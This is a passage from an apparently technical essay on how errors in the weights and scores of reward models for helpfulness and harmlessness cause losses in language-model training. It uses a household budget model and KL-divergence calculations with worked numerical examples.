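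Such errors can arise from ordinary reward learning. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A reward model that doesn't account for this motive will reward eating vegetables as a goal in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps by their long-term value, a standard method learns that value instead of the reward. Format scores in the maths experiment carry a similar risk, since a required format is useful mostly because it makes the answer easy to read or check.

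Even correct weights can do harm if developers apply them at the wrong stage. *Misaligned by Design*, a 2025 paper by David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx, studies classifiers for which some errors are worse than others, as when missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. Developers often weight the errors accordingly in training, but in both applications the paper examined, it worked better to train without these weights and adjust the predictions afterwards. For example, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor can act on any predicted probability above 10%. Their explanation is that weights in training change what the classifier is rewarded for learning, as well as how it decides. A shopping agent has no learning stage, so its weights affect only its decisions. The finding concerns classifiers, so it is only suggestive for language models,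 but it favours methods like Xiong and Singh's, which train a separate model for each objective and apply the weights later.

### Where the budget model fits

Reward scores, unlike purchased amounts, have no natural zero. A household can have exactly zero soap, but a reward model built from comparisons determines only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves a weighted sum's choices unchanged, but it can change the choices of a Cobb-Douglas function. With equal weights, scores of 1 and 4 have the same product as scores of 2 and 2, but adding 1 to each score makes the products 10 and 9. The weights in a log-linear objective therefore mean little until someone decides what a score of zero represents. The logarithm is also undefined for negative scores. When Xiong and Singh trained directly on the p-norm, they had to replace negative scores with zero, and the results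 were poor.

Training also lacks the known budget that a household has, because nobody knows in advance which combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness a model can reach. Suppose the best attainable scores a and b satisfy a^q + b^q = 1. Writing s = a^q turns log a into (log s)/q, so the problem becomes the shopping problem with every weight divided by q. The loss from wrong weights is then D/q for a total weight of 1. If the true weights are equal and the proxy weights are 3 to 1, the loss is equivalent to cutting both scores by 13.4% at q = 1, which is the ordinary budget. At q = 2, where a model can do fairly well on both objectives at once, the equivalent cut is 6.9%. At q = 0.5, where doing well on one means doing badly on the other, it is 25.0%. The loss from a given error in the weights therefore depends on a trade-off that developers discover only by training.

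A reward model can also misjudge a response, so that the score itself is wrong. The log-linear budget has no place for this error, but a different calculation covers it. Suppose the true aim is to maximise the average of R minus a penalty of β D(π‖π_0), where π gives the probabilities of the model's responses and π_0 gives the original ones. The best probabilities are

π*(y) = π_0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

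where Z makes them add up to 1. Solving for R and substituting it into the aim gives, for any π,

average R − β D(π‖π_0) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*).

The last term is zero only at π*. If training on a wrong reward produces π̂, the loss is therefore

L = β D(π̂‖π*).

The loss L is again a multiple of a KL divergence, but the wrong distribution is now the first argument. If Δ(y) is the error in the total reward for response y, then for small errors L is about the variance of Δ over the best model's responses, divided by 2β. Wrong weights and wrong scores both contribute to Δ, and an error that is the same for every response causes no loss.

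When an objective is omitted here, the loss can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest values of Δ. For example, omitting a score with a weight of 1 and a range from 0 to 1 reduces utility by at most 1. In the shopping model, the household loses all its utility if a good is omitted.

The strength of the penalty, β, determines how sensitive the model is to its weights. Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to give a response that is only helpful or one that is only harmless. Each response scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The true weights are 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness, but training reverses them. With β = 0.2, the model gives the helpful response 62% of the time instead of 38%, and the loss is 0.024. With β = 0.001, it gives the helpful response every time when it should almost never do so, and the loss is 0.1. Maura-Rivero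 and colleagues used a penalty of 0.2 and Zhu and colleagues used 0.001, though their scores are on different scales. With a weak penalty, a model trained on a weighted sum behaves much like a shopper with linear utility, for whom a small error in the weights can change the whole purchase. The calculation assumes that training reaches its maximum, but the maths experiment shows that it can fail to do so.
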